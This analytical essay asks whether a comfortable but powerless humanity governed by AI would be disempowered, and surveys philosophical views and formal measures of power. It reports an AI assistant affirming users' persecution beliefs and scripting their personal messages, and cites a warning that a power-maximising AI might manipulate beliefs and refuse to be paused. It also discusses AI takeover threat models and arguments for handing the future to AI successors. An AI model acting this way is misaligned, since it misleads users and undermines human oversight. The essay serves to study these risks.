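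The comfortable case is easier to classify than the AISI incident. The people in it can't direct, change or shut down the systems that govern them, and they can't regain that ability, so they have lost control under the EU definition and the definitions in both international reports. Someone who likes this future can agree that they have lost control without conceding that anything bad has happened.

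The senators' bill gives a different answer. It could count a chatbot's 600-word reply as a loss of control. But if a parliament asked AI systems to take over the government permanently and they did exactly that, the bill might not count it, because the systems would have followed their instructions and stayed within their intended scope.

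## Is humanity disempowered if it is comfortable but powerless?

People in the comfortable case can't overrule the AI systems that govern them, but they still run their own daily lives, and they may live to 110 in good health.

British monarchs still live in palaces but no longer rule the country. Most people would agree that the monarchy has lost its power, and few of them think this is a tragedy. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who used to work at Anthropic, said he fears that humanity could become a "useless head of state" in a machine economy it doesn't understand. But when kings lost power, other people gained it, which is a large part of why few people mind.

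### Three ways to lose power

Bales (2024) starts from two ideas of power in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't do, as a prison guard can with inmates. Power to do things is the capacity for a broad range of actions, which a hermit with a well-stocked farm can have plenty of without having power over anyone.

Bales thinks AI systems could gain immense power to do things without reducing anyone else's, although people sometimes argue that humans must lose power if AI systems gain it. If someone cures cancer and becomes rich, both the researcher and the patients can do more than before. But AI systems might also take resources that people need.

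Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment:

- **Domination** is being subject to another's illegitimate power.
- **Incapacitation** is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and something meaningful to do.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

In the comfortable case, humanity is disenfranchised but not incapacitated. AI systems could protect their position without making anyone's daily life worse. Bales suggests that they might only need to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do.

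Disenfranchisement comes in degrees and is hard to make complete. If people in the comfortable case still decide how many children to have, and each couple has one, the population will fall from 8 billion to about 8 million in ten generations. Their choices would shape civilisation more than most laws do, though nobody would be directing the outcome.

Bales's term "disenfranchised" also applies to humanity as a whole, not to individuals. If a human dictator used AI armies to rule the world, humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense, because a human would still be making the decisions. Yet nearly everyone would have as little say as in the comfortable case, and their lives would probably be much worse.

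Whether the comfortable case is also domination depends on what makes power legitimate. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays where. The coach has power over the players but doesn't disempower them, because they have agreed to the arrangement and it helps them improve.

AI systems that aim only to produce steel might keep people happy because happy people cause fewer interruptions. On one view that Bales discusses, these systems dominate people, because power over people is domination unless its holder uses it in order to benefit them. On another, the systems don't dominate people, because power isn't domination if people in fact benefit from it. Bales prefers the first view's verdict, but adds that one must weigh the harm of domination against the benefits.

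### If everyone lives well, what have they lost?

On a welfare view, an outcome is bad only if it makes someone's life worse. People who hold this view don't need to answer the question of legitimacy, because lives in the comfortable case go well. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said that people will want to be "the family pet".

The best argument for this view is that each person gives up very little. In a country with 40 million voters, one vote almost never changes the result of an election, so someone who exchanges it for 30 more years of healthy life gains far more than they lose. If everyone has made the same exchange, it is hard to say whom the change has harmed. Another benefit is that humanity can no longer start wars.

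This argument depends on what it means for a life to go well. If it means being satisfied, AI systems can make lives go well by teaching people to want less. If it means having certain goods, such as health, friendship and knowledge, someone has to decide whether a say in public affairs is one of them. If a say is one of them, people in the comfortable case aren't living as well as they seem to be.

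The phrase "people live well" contains a value judgment. Two judges with opposed values could agree on people's life expectancy, income, leisure time and answers to happiness surveys, and still disagree about whether those people live well.

### A kindly master

The rulers in the comfortable case may never give anyone an order. Bales argues that AI systems have most reason to control people when the systems are strong enough to do so but still need human labour or fear human resistance. Much stronger systems might have little to gain from us and leave us alone. If so, the question is whether AI systems can dominate people without using their power.

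The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory, known as republicanism, says that people are free only if nobody dominates them. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to respect the interests of the people affected, as they see them. A horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes still isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any time.

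Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this theory to a 1970 remark attributed to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Many researchers have since looked for ways to ensure that powerful AI is friendly. Sparrow, also a philosopher, thinks they are missing the point, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets".

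Sparrow considers several ways people might remain free under a superintelligent AI and rejects each of them. A ruler who is kind, or who asks people what they want and then does it, can stop doing so. Citizens are free under a government because they can challenge its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligent AI. Even an AI that will never want to harm people would still have the power to do so. People would be free only if the system's design made it impossible for it to act against them. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a system, and warns that locking in its motives forever could also lock in its mistakes about what is good for us.

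Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail it with AI, since they would have good reason to keep its favor. Researchers could check that prediction. But people who had lived comfortably for generations might pass easily because it had never occurred to them that the AI systems could turn on them.

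*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) replies to Sparrow's argument by applying it to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in our choices, and we could neither vote God out nor meet God as an equal. So if Sparrow's argument works, we should also hope that God doesn't exist, which many people who value freedom would find hard to accept.

Luck concludes that we shouldn't want to be completely free. He imagines people who become so corrupted by luxury that they decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. They succeed if their AI can't act against their interests, so an AI that can, and stops them, seems better. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents have to dominate their children to some extent, because removing that power would deprive children of care and intimacy.

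The comparison with parents is weaker than it looks. Luck acknowledges that adults lack the vulnerabilities that can justify a parent's power. Children also grow up and take charge of their own lives, which people in the comfortable case would never do.

Even if Luck is right, the reply doesn't show that people would be free. Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but argues that this might be worth it. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become AI's pets. They largely agree about the power a superintelligence would have over people, and disagree mainly about how much the loss of freedom matters.

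Pettit's account also makes domination easier to investigate, because researchers need to find out whether people can challenge a decision or remove a ruler, not whether the ruler is kind. But someone first has to choose Pettit's account over the view that power is legitimate when it benefits people, and that choice is a value judgment.

### Wanting what you are given

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. In one of Sen's examples, someone who is fasting eats as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Similarly, a citizen who chooses not to vote has the same effect on the law as a person in the comfortable case, but the citizen could vote next time.

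Nussbaum includes taking part in political decisions on her list of central capabilities. On that view, people who are comfortable but powerless are partly incapacitated. Bales's definition seems to exclude this case only because he has people's day-to-day lives in mind.

The capability view also explains why a survey might not settle the matter. Suppose 96% of people in the comfortable case say that they are happy with how things are run. They may have stopped wanting power because they have never had any and never will, just as the fox in Aesop's fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call preferences formed in this way adaptive preferences.

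AI systems might also encourage this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote, describes a future in which AI systems produce most news, art and entertainment, and many people have AI companions. Bales notes that AI systems could influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what people believe and want. Lukes would call this power. Bales doesn't count it as disenfranchisement, but thinks it raises similar issues.

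The objection to discounting people's preferences is that it is paternalistic. Pettit says that you treat someone paternalistically when you replace their view of their interests with your own because you think theirs is inferior. A philosopher who tells contented people that they are really prisoners does something uncomfortably similar.

The objection is stronger because people's upbringing also shapes their wish for self-government. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the modern Western idea of individual freedom as a source of human flourishing would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. If we discount people's contentment because they grew up under AI systems, we may also have to discount the value people place on voting because they grew up in a democracy.

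Evidence can help a little. A woman who ran a city for 20 years and was glad to hand it over to an AI system knows what she gave up, so her contentment counts for more than that of her grandson, who grew up without that power. Investigators could also find out whether the AI systems had hidden unwelcome news or discouraged people from thinking about politics. But no investigation can identify the upbringing that gives people their true preferences. People may still disagree about whether the grandson has adapted to confinement or has better things to do than govern, depending on how much they value self-government.

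### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could end up in something like the comfortable case without a coup or a vote. Companies, governments and individuals hand over one task after another because AI systems do them better, and anyone who refuses falls behind. Eventually people are disempowered, which the paper defines as being "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

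The paper separates relative from absolute disempowerment in three areas of life.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People stay rich, but AI systems make a growing share of the decisions | People struggle to afford necessities, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy |
| Culture | Human art flourishes, but people can't steer the wider culture | People can't understand the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
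| State | Public services are excellent and people still vote, but their votes have little effect | People struggle to keep basic freedoms under a state that doesn't need them |

People can become richer and relatively weaker at the same time. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy. If the economy grew a thousandfold and their share fell to 1%, they would spend about 14 times as much as they do now. The psychologist Pratto (2016) defines power as the possibility of meeting one's goals, which makes it absolute rather than relative. By that standard, these consumers may well have gained power.

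Whether comfortable but powerless people are disempowered depends on their goals. Someone who wants a better kitchen needs only enough money to buy one, but someone who wants a particular piece of land has to outbid everyone else. Duvenaud expects a long period in which people enjoy their "luxury apartments" while the machine economy keeps growing, until land, energy or something else becomes scarce and people have to compete with the machines for it. He compares these people to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

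"Relative" is a good description of a shrinking share of the economy, since a small share of a huge economy may still be a fortune. But it doesn't fit political power well, because people either have a right to overrule the government or they don't, and in the comfortable case they don't.

The paper's own judgments about relative disempowerment differ from one area to another. In culture, it is "not obviously bad in and of itself". In the economy, the paper calls it an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its choosing. People with opposed values could agree that AI systems make 90% of economic decisions, but not necessarily that this is an enormous loss. (Nor does heavy reliance on AI always mean that people have lost power. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out,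 people who use AI to write all their code aren't necessarily disempowered.)

Kulveit and colleagues give a further reason to worry that doesn't depend on how much anyone values power. They think that governments and economies have served people largely because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. States that depend on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and a state that depended on AI might be even less responsive. If that is right, relative disempowerment is likely to become absolute, with people losing their comfort as well as their power.

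This is a prediction, and evidence could count for or against it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. But even if the prediction is true, it shows only that the comfortable case is unstable, not that it would be bad if it lasted.

### Governing ourselves

People who value collective self-government think that a comfortable but powerless humanity would be disempowered, because they care about who makes the laws as well as whether the laws are good. A village choir would gain little by miming to a perfect recording, because the point was for the villagers to sing. Similarly, people who argue over a budget and pass a mediocre one have governed themselves, which they wouldn't have done if they had been handed an excellent one.

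This explains why the comfortable case can look like a loss even when nobody is worse off in any other way. It also explains why keeping elections wouldn't necessarily help, since the people elected might not really be making the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still formally make them but rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

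The hardest objection to this view is that if a comfortable life without self-government is a catastrophe, then most of human history was one too. Most people who ever lived had almost no control over their governments, and their lives were much less comfortable. Duvenaud himself calls liberal democracy an "aberration".

One answer is that medieval peasants could still revolt, and their rulers knew it. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police, and those people can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues fear that automated surveillance and weapons could remove this last check. On this answer, the comfortable case is new and terrible because the powerlessness is permanent. This is a good reply, but it implies that self-government matters less than the chance of regaining it.

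Humanity as a whole has never governed itself, since there has never been a worldwide election, though some countries have. In the comfortable case, a Danish voter would lose something that the subject of an absolute monarch never had. Someone who values self-government may therefore see a great loss in one country and hardly any in another, even though humanity is disenfranchised, in Bales's term, either way.

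### Handing over to worthy successors

Others think that humans have no special claim to run the world forever. 80,000 Hours mentions that humanity might one day be happy to leave the future to AI systems that it considers "worthy descendants". Every generation already hands the world to the next and has no veto after it dies. If the AI systems were conscious, wise and happy, insisting that the next generation be human might be mere favouritism.

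In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) thinks that advanced AI systems might have a just claim to political rights, and that sharing power with them may ultimately be right. He wants people to keep control until they are mature enough to understand that choice, but he doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to power over the systems they build.

Wiblin put a stronger version to Duvenaud. If some things are valuable regardless of what anyone thinks of them, machines could take over and create a wonderful future that no human had endorsed. Duvenaud replied that value ultimately depends on what is in our heads. He also made the more practical argument that people who stay in control can always choose the machines' future later, if it really is so good.

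That argument should appeal to anyone who is unsure which future is best. It won't persuade someone who expects humans to be selfish, because selfish people might stay in control and never choose the better future.

The successor view may approve of the comfortable case, but it gives little reason to keep people comfortable. Duvenaud imagines a family, or a small commune, living happily on an acre of land. The government comes to see them as criminally decadent, because the same resources could support millions of virtual beings who are more deserving by some standard. Someone who thinks the handover was no loss because AI systems matter as much as we do will find it hard to object to those systems taking the land.

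It also depends heavily on what "worthy" means. Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether an AI system is sentient, so the successors might take over before anyone knows whether they are.

### Changing one feature at a time

The comfortable case leaves several details open, and some of these views depend on them much more than others. In the basic version, AI systems took over gradually and nobody voted for it. People can't take power back or move somewhere else. The AI systems decide for themselves what is good for people, and nobody has asked later generations whether they agree.

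**Consent.** Suppose that 90% of the first generation had voted for the handover. The vote would change how the handover happened, but not how much power people have today. Anyone who thinks that consent makes power legitimate, as it helps to do in the basketball coach's case, would see less domination or none. On Pettit's view there would be just as much, because people still couldn't challenge the decisions that affect them.

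**Reversibility.** Now suppose that people can vote every ten years to take their powers back, and that the AI systems would comply. This is a large change even if nobody ever votes to do it, because people who can overrule their rulers are no longer really powerless. But the right could become unusable in practice. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills that AI is about to make redundant. After a century without human judges, engineers or tax officials, taking back power might cause a famine. Evidence could show how usable the right still was.

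If anyone who disliked AI rule could move to an island governed by humans, individuals would be able to do more, and the islanders would have their own laws. But people would gain little influence over the rest of civilisation, because threatening to leave puts no pressure on rulers who don't need them. On Sparrow's view, even the islanders wouldn't be free, since the AI systems could take the island at any time.

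The AI systems might work out what people would want if they were well informed and had thought carefully, and then do it. Their policy would change if those wishes changed, which researchers could test, so people would have some influence over civilisation. Bales similarly argues that if AI systems carried out a plan after humans were extinct, humanity would in a sense still be directing events. Sparrow would answer that if people can't dismiss the AI systems that serve them, those systems are really their masters.

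Someone also has to decide which wishes count as considered, and whether reflection has improved a wish or replaced it with a different one. If 80% of people want to bring back boxing, but the AI systems decide against it because they conclude that people wouldn't want it on reflection, then what people actually want has had no effect.

**Later generations.** Finally, suppose that the AI systems ask everyone at the age of 20 whether they approve, and 95% say yes. Asking gives people back some power only if their answers could change something. The result will reassure someone who thinks that each generation has to agree for itself, but someone who worries about adaptive preferences will want to know whether schooling shaped the answers.

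The table gives each view's verdict on whether people have lost something important.

| Version | Welfare | Republicanism | Capabilities | Self-government | Successors | What has changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | No | Yes | Yes, if politics is on the list | Yes | No, if the AI systems are worthy | – |
| First generation consented | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No, if worthy | Only the evaluation |
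| People can take power back | No | Little, unless the right is hollow | Little, unless the right is hollow | Much less | No, if worthy | The facts about power |
| People can leave | No | Yes | Less | Less for those who leave | No, if worthy | The facts about power |
| AI systems follow considered wishes | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No, if worthy | The facts, and whether they amount to power |
| Later generations approve | No | Yes | Depends how they came to approve | Disputed | No, if worthy | Only the evaluation |

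In the rows marked "only the evaluation", history or opinion has changed, but nobody has gained any ability they lacked in the basic case. The verdicts on welfare and successors stay the same throughout because neither view treats power as valuable in itself. People who hold those views can agree that humanity is disenfranchised without thinking this bad in itself, just as a republican can agree that the British monarch is.

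### Carlsmith's two premises

Carlsmith's argument about AI risk separates whether humanity will lose power from whether that would be terrible. It has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The fifth is that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended will permanently disempower roughly all of humanity, which Carlsmith put at 40%. The sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe, which he put at 95%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also separates the two claims.

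Multiplying the first five probabilities gives

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% ≈ 5.4%

as the chance of disempowerment by this route. Including the sixth lowers it to about 5.1%, the chance of an existential catastrophe. (In 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.) Someone who accepted the first five numbers but was much more hopeful about a future run by AI might put the sixth at 30%. Their chance of catastrophe would be only 1.6%.

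Only part of that difference comes from values. Carlsmith doubts that all highly intelligent systems will come to share the same good aims. If you build an AI system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't give it the aim of winning. He also mentions that the systems might be conscious and happy. These are partly questions of fact, so two people could disagree about the sixth premise because they make different predictions, value different things, or both.

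Whether the fifth premise is purely factual depends on what "disempower" means. Carlsmith compares humanity to chimpanzees, whom humans have left out of the decisions even though no single human rules the world. If "disempower" means this kind of exclusion, people who love the comfortable case and people who hate it can agree that humanity is disempowered, though they may still disagree about which decisions are large enough to matter. If the word meant domination, they would also have to agree on what makes power legitimate.

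*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticizes most versions of the argument for not discussing what kind of power they mean. It reports Bales's view that disempowerment, in many senses of the word, could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. It also notes that a leading theorem about power-seeking defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which differs from all three of Bales's senses. An AI system could seek that kind of power purely to help people.

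Carlsmith also limits the claim to disempowerment that people didn't intend. If humanity is going to share power with AI, he wants it to do so "on purpose, with full knowledge of what we were doing and why". A parliament that debates a handover for five years and then votes for it might meet this standard. It is much less clear whether gradual disempowerment counts as intended, since people choose each step without anyone choosing the end result.

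Investigators with access to every email and set of minutes could find out what each person expected to happen, but they would still have to decide how much foresight makes an outcome intentional. Someone who thinks a free people must live with its choices may require very little, while someone who thinks nobody should be able to give away humanity's future by accident will require a lot.

Even if gradual disempowerment left people as powerless as power-seeking AI would, it might not satisfy the fifth premise. The premise requires AI systems that seek power because something is wrong with their objectives, while Kulveit and colleagues describe systems that may do exactly what people ask of them.

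## Can disempowerment be measured without taking a moral side?

If people lose power a little at a time, no single event will reveal it, so several researchers have tried to measure how much power people still have. If a measure is neutral, people with opposed values would calculate the same score for the same situation. The simplest candidate is a count of the things people are free to do.

### Counting options

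Economists call the set of options open to a person an opportunity set, or menu. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer. They proposed three conditions:

- All menus with only one option offer the same freedom. Someone who can only go to prison and someone who can only go to the opera both have no choice.
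- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- If two menus both gain the same new option, or both lose the same option, their ranking stays the same.

Each condition looks harmless, but together they allow only one ranking, in which menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B if and only if A has at least as many options.

In the proof, tea alone ties with opera alone, so adding coffee to both makes {tea, coffee} tie with {opera, coffee}. Coffee alone ties with football alone, so adding opera to both makes {opera, coffee} tie with {opera, football}. All two-option menus therefore tie, and repeating these steps shows that larger menus of equal size also tie. The second condition then ranks the longer menu higher when the sizes differ.

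Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle". To find out which condition leads to it, Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, replaced the second and third with weaker versions that almost anyone would accept. The only rankings left were still based on counting, sometimes with a ceiling above which extra options add nothing. The first condition, which treats prison and the opera alike, is therefore mainly responsible for the result.

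Suppose a person in the comfortable case can choose among 1,024 leisure activities, while someone in a poorer democracy has 15 leisure activities and a vote that really decides the law. If the vote counts as one option, the first person has 64 times as many options.

The result also depends on what counts as one option. *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) describes a later proposal by Pattanaik and Xu to group similar options and count the groups. If all leisure activities are similar, the comfortable person has one group and the voter has two, so the ranking reverses. But someone has to decide whether chess is similar to surfing, and whether either is similar to voting.

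Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, defends measuring freedom by counting options. The paper responds to the objection that nobody can divide up options without taking a moral side, but its response relies on the liberal reasons for valuing liberty. Someone who thinks worthless options add nothing to a person's freedom may not share those reasons.

### Influence in bits

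Computer scientists have a related measure that they call empowerment. *Empowerment* here is a technical term, which *Empowerment* (2013) explains as a combination of how much an agent can influence its surroundings and how much of that influence it can perceive. If A is the agent's action and S is what it observes afterwards, then

empowerment = max I(A; S)

where I is the number of bits of information that the observation carries about the action. The maximum is taken over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions.

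Empowerment counts actions that have the same effect as a single choice. In an example from *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), an agent has 100 actions that all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. If one of them starts to have a different effect, the agent has two distinct choices and its empowerment rises to one bit.

When every option reliably leads to a different outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options. A comfortable person who has 1,024 leisure activities but no say in the law therefore scores 10 bits, and counts as more empowered than a voter with 16 options, who scores 4.

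A voter who decides the law alone has far more influence than a voter in a real referendum. If 40 million other people voted by tossing a coin, one more vote would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of deciding the result. That gives the voter about a hundred-millionth of a bit of influence over the result, while all the voters together, treated as one agent, have a full bit. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to measure each person's power or humanity's before they calculate anything.

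Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that the leisure example is part of a general problem. In their model, a person has one of four goals, and an AI assistant decides which controls will work. The assistant can provide seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The assistant can instead provide controls that achieve whichever goal the person has, but these give only 3.70 bits. An assistant built to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore provide the useless switches.

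An alternative is to measure whether people can get what they might want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. It tries to stay neutral by including just about any condition that a person might happen to desire. In the version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use,

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

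where C(g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it, and the sum covers all the goals. The exponent ζ is normally greater than 1, so that reliable success counts for more.

The useless switches now score nothing, but the comfortable person still scores higher than the voter. With 1,024 leisure goals that are certain to succeed, the comfortable person scores 10 bits. The goal of changing the law adds nothing to the sum because its probability of success is zero. The voter, with 16 attainable goals, still scores 4 bits. The formula treats all goals alike, just as Pattanaik and Xu treat prison and the opera alike.

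Choosing the exponent ζ also involves a judgment. Suppose one person has a 50% chance of attaining each of ten goals, and another is certain to attain three. If ζ is 1.5, the first person has more power, but if ζ is 2, the second does.

Giving an AI system the job of raising such a score could create further risks. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) warns that a system built to increase a fair total of human power might strategically manipulate people's beliefs and might sometimes refuse to be paused.

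### How much is a vote worth?

The obvious repair is to give a vote more weight than a board game. Foster suggests that a ranking without the equal-treatment condition might give each option its own weight and add up the weights. If every leisure activity has a weight of 1, the vote would need a weight of 1,009 for the voter's menu to tie with the comfortable person's. Someone bored by politics might give the vote a weight of 2, and someone who thinks self-government is most of what makes life worth living might give it 5,000. They could agree on exactly what the voter and the comfortable person can do and still rank the two lives in opposite orders.

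Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, avoid assigning weights to options. They count only "essential" options, meaning those whose removal would reduce a person's freedom. On one interpretation, an option is essential if it would be the favourite from some reasonable point of view. This excludes many worthless options, but someone has to decide which points of view are reasonable.

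Their rule can also rank menus in a cycle. Suppose one menu has three ways to petition the AI government, another has two sports, and a third has only a binding vote. Nobody would choose a petition if they could have the vote, but otherwise every option is essential. The rule then ranks the three petitions above the two sports, the two sports above the vote, and the vote above the three petitions.

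One way to rank people's power without weights or preferences is to say that a person has at least as much power as another if they can do everything the other can. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, starts from such a ranking and points out that it can't compare someone who is rich but housebound with someone who is poor but mobile. It also can't compare the voter with the comfortable person if each can do something the other can't. The ranking would give a clear answer if a government abolished elections and changed nothing else, but people rarely hand over a decision to AI without getting something in return.

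Oberman studies an AI system that only gives advice, and measures a person's power by the result they can guarantee whatever the advice is. Suppose someone follows the advice 80% of the time and otherwise decides well, and a good decision is worth 1 and a bad one 0. If the advice is always good, they average 1. If it is always bad, they average 0.2, and their power is this worst-case result.

The comfortable case scores low on this measure, however well the AI systems treat people. Oberman calls the use of the worst case a "normative commitment" and connects it with Pettit's idea of freedom. Someone who thinks people have enough power if a reliable system serves them well would use the expected result instead and get a score near 1.

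### Votes that never decide anything

Political scientists can measure power over collective decisions more directly. The Banzhaf measure, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, is calculated from every possible combination of the other voters' votes. A voter's power is the proportion of these combinations in which changing that voter's vote would change the result.

Suppose humans hold 49% of the votes in a world assembly and AI systems hold 51%, and the AI systems always vote together. Humans can never change a result, so they have no power, even if the AI systems always vote for what humans want. On Barry's account of power and luck, a voter's rate of success is the sum of their luck and their decisiveness, and humans in that case have 100% success, 100% luck and no decisiveness.

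Now suppose the AI systems split into two independent groups, with 26% and 25% of the votes. Any two of the three groups can outvote the third, so all three have equal power, and humans are decisive in half of the cases even though they have no more votes than before. Anyone who measured human power by share of votes would miss this change. To detect it, they would have to find out whether the AI systems vote independently.

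This measure is the most promising so far for the comfortable case, but researchers still have to choose which decisions to include. If humans controlled 99 decisions about street names and AI systems controlled the decision to go to war, a simple average would put human power at 99%.

Votes also matter less if someone else decides what people vote on. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) lists such agenda control as one way AI could reduce human power. In the others, fewer humans take part in decisions, or AI systems gain decision-making power of their own.

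They propose tracking decisive coalitions, which are groups able to settle a decision. Their metrics cover how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to them. The end point of the process is a single minimal coalition that decides everything, like the AI bloc with 51% of the votes. But an assembly that required unanimity would also have a single minimal coalition, consisting of everybody, so the number of coalitions is of little use unless we also know who belongs to them.

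Moon and Boudreaux also recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as government and the military, and say that these levels should reflect what legitimacy and reversibility require in each area. Researchers could count the humans in a coalition without a view about legitimacy, but they would need one to decide how many there should be.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

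All these measures concern what people are able to do. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues, asks whether people are acting on an accurate view of the world and on values of their own. A person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that:

- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate
- their value judgments are not authentic to their values
- their actions are misaligned with their values.

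The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. A transcript rarely reveals someone's deepest values, so they mainly looked for the potential for disempowerment. For example, a user who relies on Claude to judge whether a partner is a good person risks replacing their own values with Claude's. Where possible, the researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

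| | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgments | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Distorted actions | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

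In the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted, or gave them word-for-word scripts for their love lives. Some users later regretted sending messages it had scripted, saying things like "it wasn't me". The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to tell it.

The classifier is only roughly accurate. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has just four levels, from none to severe. Two people choosing levels at random would be within one level of each other more than 60% of the time.

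The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. Their ratings were also above average when there were signs that they had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that their value judgments or actions had been distorted.

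The high approval might mean that people like flattery that is bad for them or, as the researchers acknowledge, that people have a robust desire to defer. We can't tell which from the ratings, because they apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less flattering reply.

### Whose values are authentic?

The part of the definition about beliefs is the most descriptive. If Claude tells someone that a forest full of endangered species is scrubland, an ecologist can check whether that is true. It is harder to check whether an absent boyfriend is a "narcissist", because calling him one partly describes his character and partly condemns it.

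The other two parts are neutral in that they don't require anyone's values to be good, so a socialist and a libertarian can both be fully empowered. But someone has to decide which of a person's values are really theirs. By values, the researchers mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences. Suppose a woman raised in a strict religion asks Claude whether she should leave it, and she does. One observer might say that Claude talked her out of her deepest values, and another that it helped her find them. Even everything she has ever written might not settle which observer is right.

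Once someone has identified a user's values, checking whether her actions match them is easier. But the classifier must first pick out the "value-laden" actions, such as asking Claude to write a break-up message rather than to fix a spreadsheet.

The researchers made another moral choice when selecting the data. They left out conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because they thought Claude shouldn't empower people to do harm. That is reasonable, but it means the study doesn't meet Pattanaik and Xu's conditions, which would require it to treat all goals alike.

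The researchers hold that even a prisoner can be empowered within their situation, by understanding it and acting on their own values. By their definition, people who know exactly how AI systems govern them, sincerely approve and live accordingly would therefore not be disempowered at all. The researchers distinguish disempowerment in this sense from the permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so a low rate of it in the researchers' data wouldn't show that humanity was keeping its power.

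### Five numerical triggers

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, took the opposite approach and avoided people's values altogether. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* is a lightly edited copy of a question from one of its studies. The answer is yes if credible sources report that AI systems have done any one of five things in a single country:

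| What AI systems restrict | How many people? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to money | 1% of the population, or domestic assets worth 0.5% of GDP | A year |
| Voting | 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy | One national election |
| Travel | More than 3% of residents | Three months |
| Internet access | More than 10% of the population | Three months |
| Housing or jobs | More than 5% of citizens | A year |

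Most of these are easy to check, but the answer can be yes when hardly anyone would call the result disempowerment. Suppose a country has a popular law that uses AI age checks to keep children under 16 off social media, and the law works as intended. Children under 16 make up more than 10% of the population in most countries, and the question covers restrictions on parts of the internet as well as all of it, so the answer could be yes.

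It may not be possible to measure disempowerment without taking a moral side when people live comfortably. Everyone might have money, a vote, a passport, a home and fast internet, while their votes had no effect on what the AI systems did. A commenter on Manifold made a similar complaint about the term "administrative disempowerment", which they thought most people would take to mean something more like AI taking over a national government through manipulation, blackmail or force.

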